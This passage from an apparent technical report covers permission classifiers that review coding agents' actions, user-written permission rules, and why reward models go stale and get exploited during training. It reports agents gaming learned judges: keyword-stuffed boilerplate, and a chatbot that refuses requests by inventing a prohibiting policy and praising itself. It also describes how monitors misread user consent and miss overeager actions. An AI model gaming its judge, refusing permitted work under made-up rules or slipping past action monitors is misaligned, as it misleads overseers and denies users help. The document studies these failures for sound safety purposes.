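Adding the second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through more than twice as many overeager actions. Suppose the agent in the earlier examples sent all 10,000 of its daily decisions to this classifier, and ten of them were overeager. The first stage alone would block about 850 harmless actions and miss, on average, fewer than one of the ten. Both stages together would block 40 harmless actions and miss one or two. Only about one block in six would be correct, because harmless actions are much more common.

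The 17% is uncertain because it comes from nine misses out of 52, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The sample contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterward. If the classifier and the employees tend to overlook the same things, the true rate is higher.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier accepted this as permission for a force-push. In other cases it relied on the user's approval of a similar action earlier in the session. So a classifier that applies written rules can also treat a past approval as covering more than it did. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed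 the benefits.

OpenAI built a comparable system for Codex, its programming agent. Codex works inside a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections it can reach, and a second model reviews requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. After four of the refusals Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

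The sandbox accounts for most of the actions that needed no review, so a team without one should not expect the same result. Trębacz and colleagues also report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. This shows that it rarely blocks actions users would allow, but it is weak evidence of safety if those users were approving prompts without reading them. The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions in a separate test, which is a better measure of safety. The researchers warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee of security. Independent tests with deliberately ambiguous requests have also found that automated permission systems miss some actions the user did not authorize.

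### Returning control to the user

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the job. A false alarm therefore leads to one more attempt instead of interrupting the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses until the user approves the blocked action.

If false alarms were independent and occurred at the 0.4% rate, three in a row would happen about once in 16 million sets of three actions, and 20 false alarms would take an average of 5,000 harmless actions. Reaching either limit much sooner suggests a specific problem. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the company's systems, such as which servers belong to the company. They can also come from an agent that keeps trying to do something the user would not want.

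Only blocked actions count toward the limits, so the limits don't catch wrong approvals. If the classifier approves nine overeager actions and blocks none, the user gets no notification. A team that relies on auto mode still needs to audit a random sample of the approved actions.

The limits also depend on a person being present. In unattended runs, Claude Code originally stopped the process when it reached a limit. Current versions skip the blocked action and let the agent continue, which is convenient for long jobs but removes a chance for a person to look at what is going wrong.

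A refusal can also be ambiguous, because a user who refuses one command may object to only that command or to the whole approach. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several of an agent's requests, then watched it continue by another route and could not tell whether it still respected the refusals. The researchers recommend that tools let users say whether they are rejecting the command or the approach.

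### The classifier against 1,053 testers

In Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and the testers refused 13.6%. The table shows how their decisions overlapped.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding these testers as a second check after the classifier would have stopped only six more commands, raising the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The classifier's catch rate also stayed flat over a session, while the testers' fell.

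This is strong evidence that automated review works better than hurried human approval, but Anthropic ran the study on its own product, and the setting was artificial. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them but not on what, and a bad approval could not damage anything they cared about. The commands were clearly dangerous, which suits a classifier that works from a list of dangerous actions. The classifier did slightly worse on the 52 real overeager actions, where the difficulty was judging what the user had agreed to. If the vendor used only a few different commands, the 1,053 sessions tested the people much more thoroughly than the classifier.

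Most importantly, the study had no group of careful reviewers. An engineer who knows the system, has time to investigate and sees five prompts a day might catch more or fewer than 89% of such commands. Anthropic says the classifier is arguably a step backward for people who review every action carefully, and recommends that they keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

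Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A language model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, and if they switched to manual approval for their riskiest work, manual sessions would contain more harm even if both modes screened actions equally well.

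### Rules that users write themselves

A user could also decide in advance what an agent may do, but few products are built around this. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveys 21 papers and open-source systems and also examines five commercial agents. It found that the commercial agents tend to offer automated review as the only alternative to constant prompts, and that users cannot always control the review.

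*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared the three approaches with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each person supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for the tasks the user had set. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond those tasks. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model let some actions through and asked about the rest. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

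| | Approval of every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval rate when asked about overreach | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than those who judged every action (95% interval 8 to 32). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automated review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They felt just as much in control as the others did.

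The main reason was that they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when the assistant asked. Some had changed their minds within minutes. Before the simulated day, participants had said what the assistant should do in several example cases. When the assistant later asked about actions they had said it should never take, they approved 24 of 56.

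The result for automated review is weak evidence about auto mode, because the model in Yan's study could only allow an action or ask about it. It asked about all seven overreaching actions, and people then approved 46% of them. If it had blocked every action it asked about, it would have stopped all seven, but also three of the eleven actions the user needed. Much of the protection in such a system depends on whether it blocks doubtful actions or asks about them.

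Not every approval was a mistake. Almost everyone approved one of the seven actions, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and many people might be glad of that help. The study also covered only one simulated day, with no real money or data at stake. Yan added participants to the rule-writing group after the first round of recruitment, but the result was similar without them.

Broad categories made it hard for users to commit to a rule. Someone who wants the assistant to pay for the ride but not the lounge pass cannot express that with one rule about spending. Yan suggests that a system could look for patterns in a user's decisions and propose narrower rules for the user to confirm. For example, after a user approves several messages to the same colleague, the system might offer to allow messages to that colleague without asking and keep asking about everyone else.

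This approach would draft a rule from the user's past choices and let the user decide whether to accept it. The user would answer one question about a pattern instead of dozens about single messages. Nobody has tested whether people would read the proposed rules more carefully than they read permission prompts. If users approved the rules out of habit, each careless click would allow a whole class of actions.

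## How often fresh answers are needed while an agent is being trained

During training, a reward model scores an agent that changes at every step in response to those scores, whereas a deployed approval predictor mostly scores an agent that stays the same from day to day. Engineers fit the reward model to the overseer's answers about the agent's early outputs. As the agent learns, the reward model has to score outputs unlike those the overseer judged.

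### How a reward model goes stale

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* describes an experiment in which the overseer answered questions only at the start of training. The reward model learned only part of what makes good play from those early comparisons. The resulting Pong agent avoided losing points but never tried to score, and its rallies could repeat the same sequence of events endlessly.

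In the normal setup, people answered questions throughout training, but at a falling rate. For each Atari game, 500 of the 5,500 comparisons were of the untrained agent's behavior. After that, the rate of new comparisons fell by about half each time the training time doubled, so each doubling added roughly the same number. The researchers wanted a good reward model early, because a bad one could lead the agent into habits it might never lose. They also wanted enough later comparisons to keep the reward model up to date as the agent's behavior changed.

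Collecting more answers at the start would not remove the need for fresh ones later. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains that a reward model usually cannot reproduce the overseer's judgments exactly, so it fits them most closely on outputs like those in its training data. Even unlimited answers about the starting agent's outputs would only produce the best reward model for those outputs, and a different one would be better for the agent's later outputs. In a toy problem with a bumpy reward surface and a very small reward model, the agent's true reward rose at first, then fell as the agent moved away from the region where the reward model was accurate.

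Records from a commercial product suggest how quickly this can happen with human judges. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta chat model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators chose the more engaging of two responses, and Meta retrained its reward model as new batches of choices arrived. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with the annotators on recorded conversations.

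| Reward model trained on choices up to | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

On live conversations between annotators and the model, the September reward model did even worse. Its accuracy was 61% on its own batch and 50 to 51% on later ones, which is about chance. Each retraining restored accuracy without reducing it on older batches.

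Meta kept its instructions to annotators nearly constant, so a change in standards probably explains little of the drop. Gradual change in the agent can't explain all of it either, because the September reward model did as well on December's batch as on October's. The mix of users, characters and annotators may also have differed between batches. Whatever the cause, a reward model only a few weeks old was barely useful on new conversations.

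### How far an agent can train on one set of answers

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true reward rises and then falls as an agent trains against a fixed reward model. This required far more judgments than people could supply, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the overseer. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices.

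They measured how far the agent had moved by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from its starting policy:

KL = average of log(probability under the trained agent / probability under the starting agent)

The average is over the trained agent's outputs, and the logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. At 0 nats the agent hasn't changed, and at 6.25 nats its typical output is about 500 times as likely as before training. The formulas are simpler with the square root of the divergence, d = √KL, which works as a distance.

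There are two common ways to use a reward model's scores. In *best-of-n sampling*, the agent writes n outputs and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, without any training. In reinforcement learning, the scores change the agent itself. Gao and his coauthors found that a different curve fits each method:

true reward with best-of-n = d(α − βd)

true reward with reinforcement learning = d(α − β log d)

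The true reward is the simulated overseer's score, measured in standard deviations, with the starting agent's score set to zero. Roughly, α is how much the agent improves per unit of distance, and β is how quickly the reward model's errors on unfamiliar outputs offset that improvement. Each method has its own values of α and β.

The curve for best-of-n peaks where its slope is zero:

α − 2βd = 0, so d = α / (2β)

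With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25 nats. The true reward there is 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25. Best-of-n has a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, so we can calculate how many outputs it takes to reach each point.

| Outputs to choose from (n) | Divergence in nats | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.20 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
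| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 1.20 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5 | 0 |

In this example, picking the best of n = 147 outputs gives almost all the available benefit, and raising n past the peak does little harm until n is enormous. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is zero where

α − β log d − β = 0, so d = exp(α/β − 1)

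With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the true reward peaks at 1.8, where d = exp(1.5) = 4.5, or about 20 nats. Because of the exponential, a small improvement in the reward model makes a large difference. If β falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the peak moves to d = 10.3, or 106 nats, and the true reward there rises to 3.1. The curve cannot be right very close to the starting point, because its slope there would be infinite.

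Reinforcement learning needs a much larger divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so a safe limit for one method can't be used to set a limit for the other. A common precaution is to subtract a penalty from the reward as the agent moves away from its starting policy. In these experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early, and at any given divergence the true reward was no higher than without it.

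A larger reward model lowers β for both methods. For best-of-n, α also changes smoothly with reward model size, while for reinforcement learning a single value of α fits every size. The agent's size matters less. Agents with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, although the larger one started better and gained less.

More labels also raise the true reward and reduce overoptimization, though α and β follow a less regular pattern. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times did not. The threshold probably doesn't apply to current reward models, which start from much stronger language models, and even at the time it conflicted with some of OpenAI's other internal findings.

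Direct alignment methods train a language model on the overseer's comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the true reward and found that the reinforcement-learning curve fitted these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for response length did not prevent the decline in true reward. So dropping the reward model doesn't remove the need for fresh answers.

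### What several rounds of answers add

Gao and colleagues also used their curve to estimate the value of stopping to collect fresh answers. Suppose the agent covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a newly trained reward model for each. Each round covers d/k and adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) to the true reward. Over k rounds this comes to

d(α − β log d + β log k)

The gain over a single round is therefore βd log k. In the reinforcement-learning example, with α = 1, β = 0.4 and d = 4.5, one round gives a true reward of 1.8, two rounds give 3.0, four give 4.3 and eight give 5.5. Each doubling adds about 1.2, but the first doubling takes one more set of answers and the third takes four more.

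The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add across rounds. It must fail after enough rounds, since the true reward can't grow forever. If the overseer can give only a fixed number of answers, more rounds mean fewer new answers in each.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of fresh feedback. In each round, a simulated overseer compared pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the team trained a new reward model and then a small language model. In the first round, continued training drove the true reward below that of the starting model. This did not happen in later rounds, and the gap between predicted and true reward narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

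Training each reward model on the answers from all rounds worked best, partly because this provided more answers. But the agent avoided the collapse even when the team used only the latest round's answers, the same number as in the first round. Fresh answers therefore helped even when they didn't increase the total.

The results also depended on where the agent started each round, and restarting from the original model was the most reliable choice. When the team instead continued training the latest model, that model became overoptimized again in the second round and didn't recover, even with a new reward model. Restarting takes more computing and limits how far the agent can move from the original model. Distances also don't add up across rounds when the agent restarts, so the experiment is not a direct test of the formula.

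### Four schedules compared

In a Google DeepMind study of efficient exploration, Asghari and colleagues compared four schedules, from asking all the questions in advance to updating after every batch. They trained the same nine-billion-parameter language model under each schedule, using up to 200,000 prompts in batches of 64.

| Schedule | Model that writes the responses | When the models change | Choice of responses to compare |
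|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Once, after all the choices are in | Two at random |
| Periodic | The most recently retrained model | Every 400 batches, or 25,600 choices | Two at random |
| Online | The current model | After every batch of 64 choices | Two at random out of 16 |
| Information-directed | The current model | After every batch of 64 choices | The two out of 16 whose comparison is most uncertain |

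Under the periodic schedule, the team retrained both the reward model and the language model from their starting points each time, using every choice so far. A shorter period gives better results but requires more retraining. The online schedule avoids this retraining by adjusting both models slightly after each batch. After 20,000 choices, it has updated them about 310 times, while the periodic schedule has not yet retrained them.

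The information-directed schedule adds an ensemble of 100 small networks to the reward model, which increases its size by less than 5%. It uses the networks' disagreement to choose questions, as Dwaracherla and colleagues did with ten networks. For every prompt, the system compares all 120 pairs of its 16 responses and asks about the pair for which the networks' predictions of the overseer's choice vary most. If half the networks predict a 10% chance and half predict 90%, the variance is 0.16. If all of them predict 50%, the variance is zero, so the method ignores pairs of responses that the networks agree are equally good. For a prompt about whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

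*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* had already used the variance of an ensemble to choose comparisons, but the ensemble had only three networks, and on some tasks this did worse than choosing at random. The larger ensemble may measure uncertainty better, but the tasks and training methods also differ too much to tell.

With frequent updates, the language model's performance dropped suddenly after some number of batches, which Asghari and colleagues call "tanking". Going back to an earlier version of the model or training more slowly limited the damage, but both gave worse final results than the remedy the team adopted.

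The team's remedy was to add a small positive number, the *affirmative nudge*, to every training signal. The usual signal is p − 1/2, where p is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a response wins its comparison. A response with a 70% chance of winning gets +0.2, which makes it more likely, and its rival gets −0.2, which makes it less likely. With a nudge of 0.01, for example, the signals would be +0.21 and −0.19. This may help because lowering the probability of a poor response does not determine what the model will write instead, and over many updates the replacement could be worse.

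The overseer was giving fresh answers on every batch when performance dropped, and the solution did not involve those answers. A decline during training therefore does not prove that the reward model is out of date, and asking the overseer more questions won't always fix it.

The study's tenfold reduction, from 200,000 choices to fewer than 20,000, comes from comparing the information-directed schedule with the offline one. The team measured performance by how often the trained model's responses beat the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts. The reduction combines the effects of frequent updates, better questions and a different training rule, so frequent updates alone should produce a smaller one.

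The paper's much larger figure, a 1,000-fold reduction in the number of choices needed, is a projection. The team fitted a curve to each schedule's results and extended both curves until one million choices under the information-directed schedule matched one billion under the offline one. The experiments had only 200,000 training prompts, so the offline curve was extended to 5,000 times that number. Small errors in the fitted curves could greatly change the projected reduction.

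The simulated overseer, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, also carried out the final evaluation. It answered instantly, without fatigue or changes in its standards. Its speed matters because training pauses for answers after every 64 prompts. If each comparison took a minute, one person would need 64 minutes per batch and about 333 hours for 20,000 choices, leaving the training hardware idle most of the time. Sixty-four people answering at once could finish each batch in a minute. A small team may do better with a longer period between requests, even if that takes more answers in total.

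### Reusing old answers

Ackermann and colleagues tried to keep a reward model current without asking the overseer anything new. They gave more weight to old comparisons whose responses the current agent would be likely to write, then retrained the reward model. Each comparison's weight is

(current probability of A / starting probability of A) × (current probability of B / starting probability of B)

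where A and B are the two responses. If the agent is now three times as likely to write A and half as likely to write B, the comparison counts 1.5 times. With enough data, this gives the same result as fitting the reward model to comparisons of the current agent's own responses.

When data is limited, a few comparisons with large weights can dominate the retraining of the reward model. If training makes each word of two 50-word summaries 10% more likely, the weight for that pair is almost 14,000. To prevent this, the researchers limited large weights with a further adjustment and also raised the weights to the power of 0.001, which alone turns 14,000 into 1.01. Most of the old comparisons therefore counted almost equally in the retraining.

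Even so, the method as a whole worked well. In summarization with a one-billion-parameter model, a simulated overseer preferred the agent's summaries to reference summaries 63% of the time after standard training, 71% after one retraining of the reward model, and 74% after two. The gains on chatbot tasks were smaller, about three to four percentage points.

Much of the improvement may have come from a change to the penalty that standard training applies when the agent moves away from its starting policy. After each retraining, the researchers measured the penalty from the agent's latest policy instead, because the new reward model should be accurate there. In a separate single-run comparison, standard training scored 59.6%, and changing only the penalty raised this to 67.5%. The full method with one retraining scored 68.6%, so most of its gain came from letting the agent move further. With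 two retrainings, it scored 71.7%. Weakening the original penalty did not do as well as changing where it was measured from.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) also avoid new human answers in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*. Their reward model takes the agent's internal representations as an extra input, and at each training step a small part of it learns to widen the gap between the scores of the responses it rated highest and lowest. They report that the method raised win rates on a chatbot test by 5.2% to 8.0%. But because the reward model supplies its own labels, further training strengthens the mistake if it ranks a bad response highest.

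Reweighting cannot supply judgments the overseer never gave, either. Suppose the agent that manages a company's servers learns during training to save time by switching off backups. If none of the old comparisons involved backups, no choice of weights will reveal what the overseer thinks of this. These methods can keep a set of answers useful for longer, but a team still needs fresh ones to find out whether the agent has begun to act in ways the old answers don't cover.

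### Updating on a schedule or after a decline

A team can collect fresh answers at fixed intervals, or check the agent's work regularly and update the reward model only when that work gets worse. Ye and Benton used fixed intervals for fine-tuned predictors and regular checks for prompted ones.

The best interval depends on what an update costs and how quickly the reward model deteriorates. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) describes this as a trade-off between the cost of retraining and the cost of keeping a stale model. Suppose an update costs c, and the loss at each training step grows by a for every step since the last update. If the team updates every T steps, the average cost per step is about

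c/T + aT/2

which is lowest when T = √(2c/a). If an update takes 1,500 answers at $1 each and the loss grows by 1.2 cents per step, the best interval is 500 steps. If answers cost four times as much, the best interval only doubles, to 1,000 steps.

This calculation assumes steady deterioration. When deterioration is irregular, updating only when needed can save money. In a simulation of a drifting model, *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) found that retraining in response to errors balanced cost and accuracy significantly better than retraining at regular intervals.

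In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) found that methods that retrain whenever they detect a change in the data do so far too often when retraining is expensive. A change may be real but too small to justify the cost. Their method predicts the accuracy of the old model and of a retrained one, then retrains only if the difference justifies the cost. It had a lower total cost than the alternatives on seven datasets.

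Those three studies concern models whose data change for outside reasons, such as new kinds of fraud. In reinforcement learning, training itself causes the change, so the team can better predict when it will happen. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of training steps, so the distance d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Updates at equal intervals therefore follow roughly equal changes in the agent, which is a good argument for a fixed schedule.

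Checks that use fresh answers also take more of the overseer's time than they seem to. Suppose the overseer approves 86% of the agent's outputs and judges 100 of them at each check. The difference in approval rate between two checks has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points, so the rate would have to fall by about 10 points to stand out clearly from chance. To detect a fall of 5 points, each check would need nearly 400 answers. The team can reuse these answers as training data afterward.

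Noisy answers make a decline in the predictor's accuracy harder to detect. When Nie and colleagues tested reward models on choices by single annotators, the trained models scored 59 to 60%, hardly better than the 59% of an untrained one. On pairs where three annotators agreed, the trained models scored about 71% and the untrained one 67%. A check that uses several judgments on each of a few cases may therefore reveal more than one that uses single judgments on many cases.

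A rise in predicted approval can also be a warning, and checking for it takes no human time. Meta compares each new version of its chat model with the previous one using two reward models, one trained on conversations with real users and the other on internal conversations. Version 12 had a win rate of 70.7% under the first reward model but only 43.7% under the second. Among users, one measure of engagement barely changed and the other fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a large gap between the two reward models as a warning and tries to keep a new version's win rate below 65%. The next three versions stayed within the limit and did better with users. However, the limit is based mainly on one failure, and comparing the two reward models would not reveal an error they share.

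A team that waits for a decline before updating the reward model may act too late. Ye and Benton found overoptimization difficult to reverse, and so did Wolf and colleagues when they continued training the latest model. A team that relies on checks should save copies of the agent during training and, when it updates the reward model, return to a copy from before the decline. It can also set a maximum interval between updates and update sooner if a check or a jump in predicted approval suggests a problem.

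## How agents come to exploit the predictor's errors

Testing a reward model on random outputs measures its typical error. But training and best-of-n sampling search for high scores, and an output can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overestimates it. These overestimates matter more as the search gets harder.

### Selecting for overestimates

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for business decisions. In its simplest example, quoted in the wiki entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero. An analyst scores each one with a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three scores still averages 0.85. With 100 options the highest score averages 2.5, and with 1,000 it averages 3.2.

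The analyst in this example is disappointed but loses nothing, because the options are equally good. Smith and Winkler confirm in their 2007 correction to the paper that the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart. The choice does harm when the scores are less accurate for some kinds of option than for others. Suppose nine outputs in ten are ordinary, with a true value of 1, and the reward model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.5. The tenth is unusual and has a true value of 0. The reward model's training data included few outputs like it, so the model's errors on such outputs have a standard deviation of 2.

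| Outputs to choose from | Chance that the highest score goes to an unusual output | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 10 | About 20% | 0.80 |
| 100 | About 76% | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.00 |

A random test would show no bias in the scores of either kind. In practice, ordinary outputs also differ in quality, so a little selection usually improves results before further selection worsens them, as in the curves Gao and colleagues measured. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward in best-of-n sampling has at most one turning point as n grows. If the reward rises and then falls, they call its peak the hacking threshold.

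### Finding a loophole by accident

An agent can learn to exploit the predictor's errors without intending to. In reinforcement learning, if the agent happens to produce an output that the predictor overrates, the reward makes similar outputs more likely at the next step.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used this to predict which of a judge's errors an agent would exploit first. They trained a small language model on math problems, with an AI judge's verdict as the only reward. They also listed 14 kinds of worthless answer that such judges sometimes accept, such as a stray symbol or a stock opening phrase. For each kind they calculated

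exposure = responses per training step × chance that the agent writes it × chance that the judge accepts it

With 256 responses per step, a worthless answer that the agent writes 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. A second worthless answer that the agent writes only 0.5% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time earns about 1.2. The first answer is therefore more likely to cause trouble, even though the judge is more likely to accept the second when it appears.

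The agent learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, all on hard problems. A worthless answer that the judge accepts on a hard problem is often the only rewarded answer in its group, so training strengthens it about 2.6 times as much as on easy problems. The first kind of answer the agent exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. The judge's ordinary accuracy predicted exploitation worse than chance. On hard problems, agents exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs and a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one.

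The researchers first had to fine-tune the model on examples of these habits. The original model wrote such answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and without this fine-tuning it exploited nothing within 300 training steps. The result therefore explains which loophole comes first better than it explains how often loopholes appear in ordinary training. It also suggests a quick test, in which a team samples its agent before training, picks out the strange outputs, and checks which of them the reward model scores highly.

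An agent that can reason about its judge can find the judge's errors without relying on chance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated optimizer that rewrote another AI system's prompt to earn better ratings from a judge. The optimizer noticed that the judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords. Without breaking any rule, it made the system begin every explanation with a stock passage that was full of those keywords but added nothing of value.

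An agent like this could exploit an error the first time it had the chance, so low exposure before training would be little evidence of safety. It could also behave well on the kinds of cases the overseer usually checks, which would make targeted checks less reliable. Random audits that it cannot foresee would still give an unbiased estimate of the error rate.

### Frozen reward models in Atari games

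*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), by Ibarz, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI, gave an early demonstration of how much fresh answers matter. The team trained agents on nine games without showing them the score. The agents first imitated an expert player, then learned from a reward model that the team kept updating with new comparisons, up to 6,800 per game. In most runs, a program that knew the true score made the comparisons instead of a person.

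The team then froze the reward model from the most successful run of each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. Although the new agent had a fully trained reward model from the first step, it did not do significantly better in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, its predicted reward rose sharply while its true score collapsed.

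Each frozen reward model had already trained one agent to play well, but it had learned from that agent's mistakes, and the new agent made different ones. When feedback continued during training, the annotator could mark an exploit as bad as soon as it became common. Performance still dropped temporarily in some of these runs, especially when the annotator's answers were noisy, but Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models.

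That is good evidence for continued feedback in games where a clip of under two seconds usually shows whether the agent is playing well, but weaker evidence for it in tasks where an exploit also looks good to the overseer.

### Language models and learned judges

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with chatbots. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, stood in for the overseer and scored responses from 0 to 9. The team fine-tuned smaller judges on about 164,000 of its scores, then used each judge to train three chatbots.

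The judges that answered without reasoning agreed well with the overseer on a fixed test. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. Even so, most of the chatbots reached the maximum score from their judge while their scores from the overseer fell. Larger judges delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Detailed rubrics written by the overseer raised the judge's agreement to 0.90, but the chatbots still exploited it.

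Chatbots trained with judges that reasoned before scoring also earned high scores from the overseer, although these judges agreed with the overseer about as much as judges that didn't reason. One such chatbot, based on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, learned to earn these scores by refusing the user's request, inventing a policy that prohibited it, and adding a note praising the refusal. It did this in all of the 100 or so outputs the researchers inspected. The overseer model still gave such responses high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick.

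The same chatbot scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. Gemini 2.5, a far stronger model, scored 85.2%. Both an AI overseer and an independent AI evaluator can therefore share a weakness with the predictor that learned from the overseer. This is another reason to be cautious about Ye and Benton's results, which also relied on an AI overseer.

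The overseer model's hidden weaknesses made the results of this study hard to interpret. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a known error. They gave responses a bonus for a feature such as self-praise or particular words, and tracked the judge's score with and without the bonus. In six of eight settings, the score with the bonus kept climbing while the score without it fell or stalled.

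Exploitation began anywhere from training step 68 to step 478. It began earlier when the rewarded feature tended to appear in good answers anyway, probably because training then strengthened both together. A predictor's most dangerous errors may therefore be those that overvalue features common in good work, such as a confident summary. The damage could fail to show up on general benchmarks. A model trained with a bonus for particular words scored 44.4 on a health benchmark, compared with 47.4 for one trained without any bonus, but the two scored 10.5 and 10.6 on Arena-Hard.

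### Why a low average error is not enough

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, by Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues, explains mathematically why a reward model can do well in testing and still produce bad results when used for training. The model's average error depends on how often each kind of behavior appears in the test data, and training changes how often the agent behaves in each of those ways.

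Suppose the agent that manages a company's servers has many ways to finish a job, and one of them switches off the backups. This method appears once in 10,000 training cases. The reward model scores every other method correctly, at 0.9 or less, but it scores this one 1 when the overseer would give it 0. The reward model's average error on the training data is therefore 0.0001. An agent that maximizes predicted reward will switch off the backups every time, and the reward model's average error on that agent's work will be 1.

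A small enough average error would rule this out. If the average error is ε and the rarest method makes up a share p of the data, the error on any one method is at most ε/p. The agent's choice can then be worse than the best method by at most

loss ≤ ε / p

To keep the loss below 0.01 when p is 1/10,000, the average error must be below one in a million. Fluri and colleagues prove that a sufficiently low error guarantees a good policy, but also that for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic datasets on which the optimal policy is bad. For a language model, the rarest possible output has a probability so close to zero that no test could establish a low enough error. In practice, training does not find every possible output, so the risk depends on which errors the agent can reach.

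### When the agent supplies the training data

Retraining the reward model on the agent's latest outputs should correct the errors the agent exploits. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) argues that retraining can also make the exploitation worse, because the agent's behavior determines what the reward model learns next.

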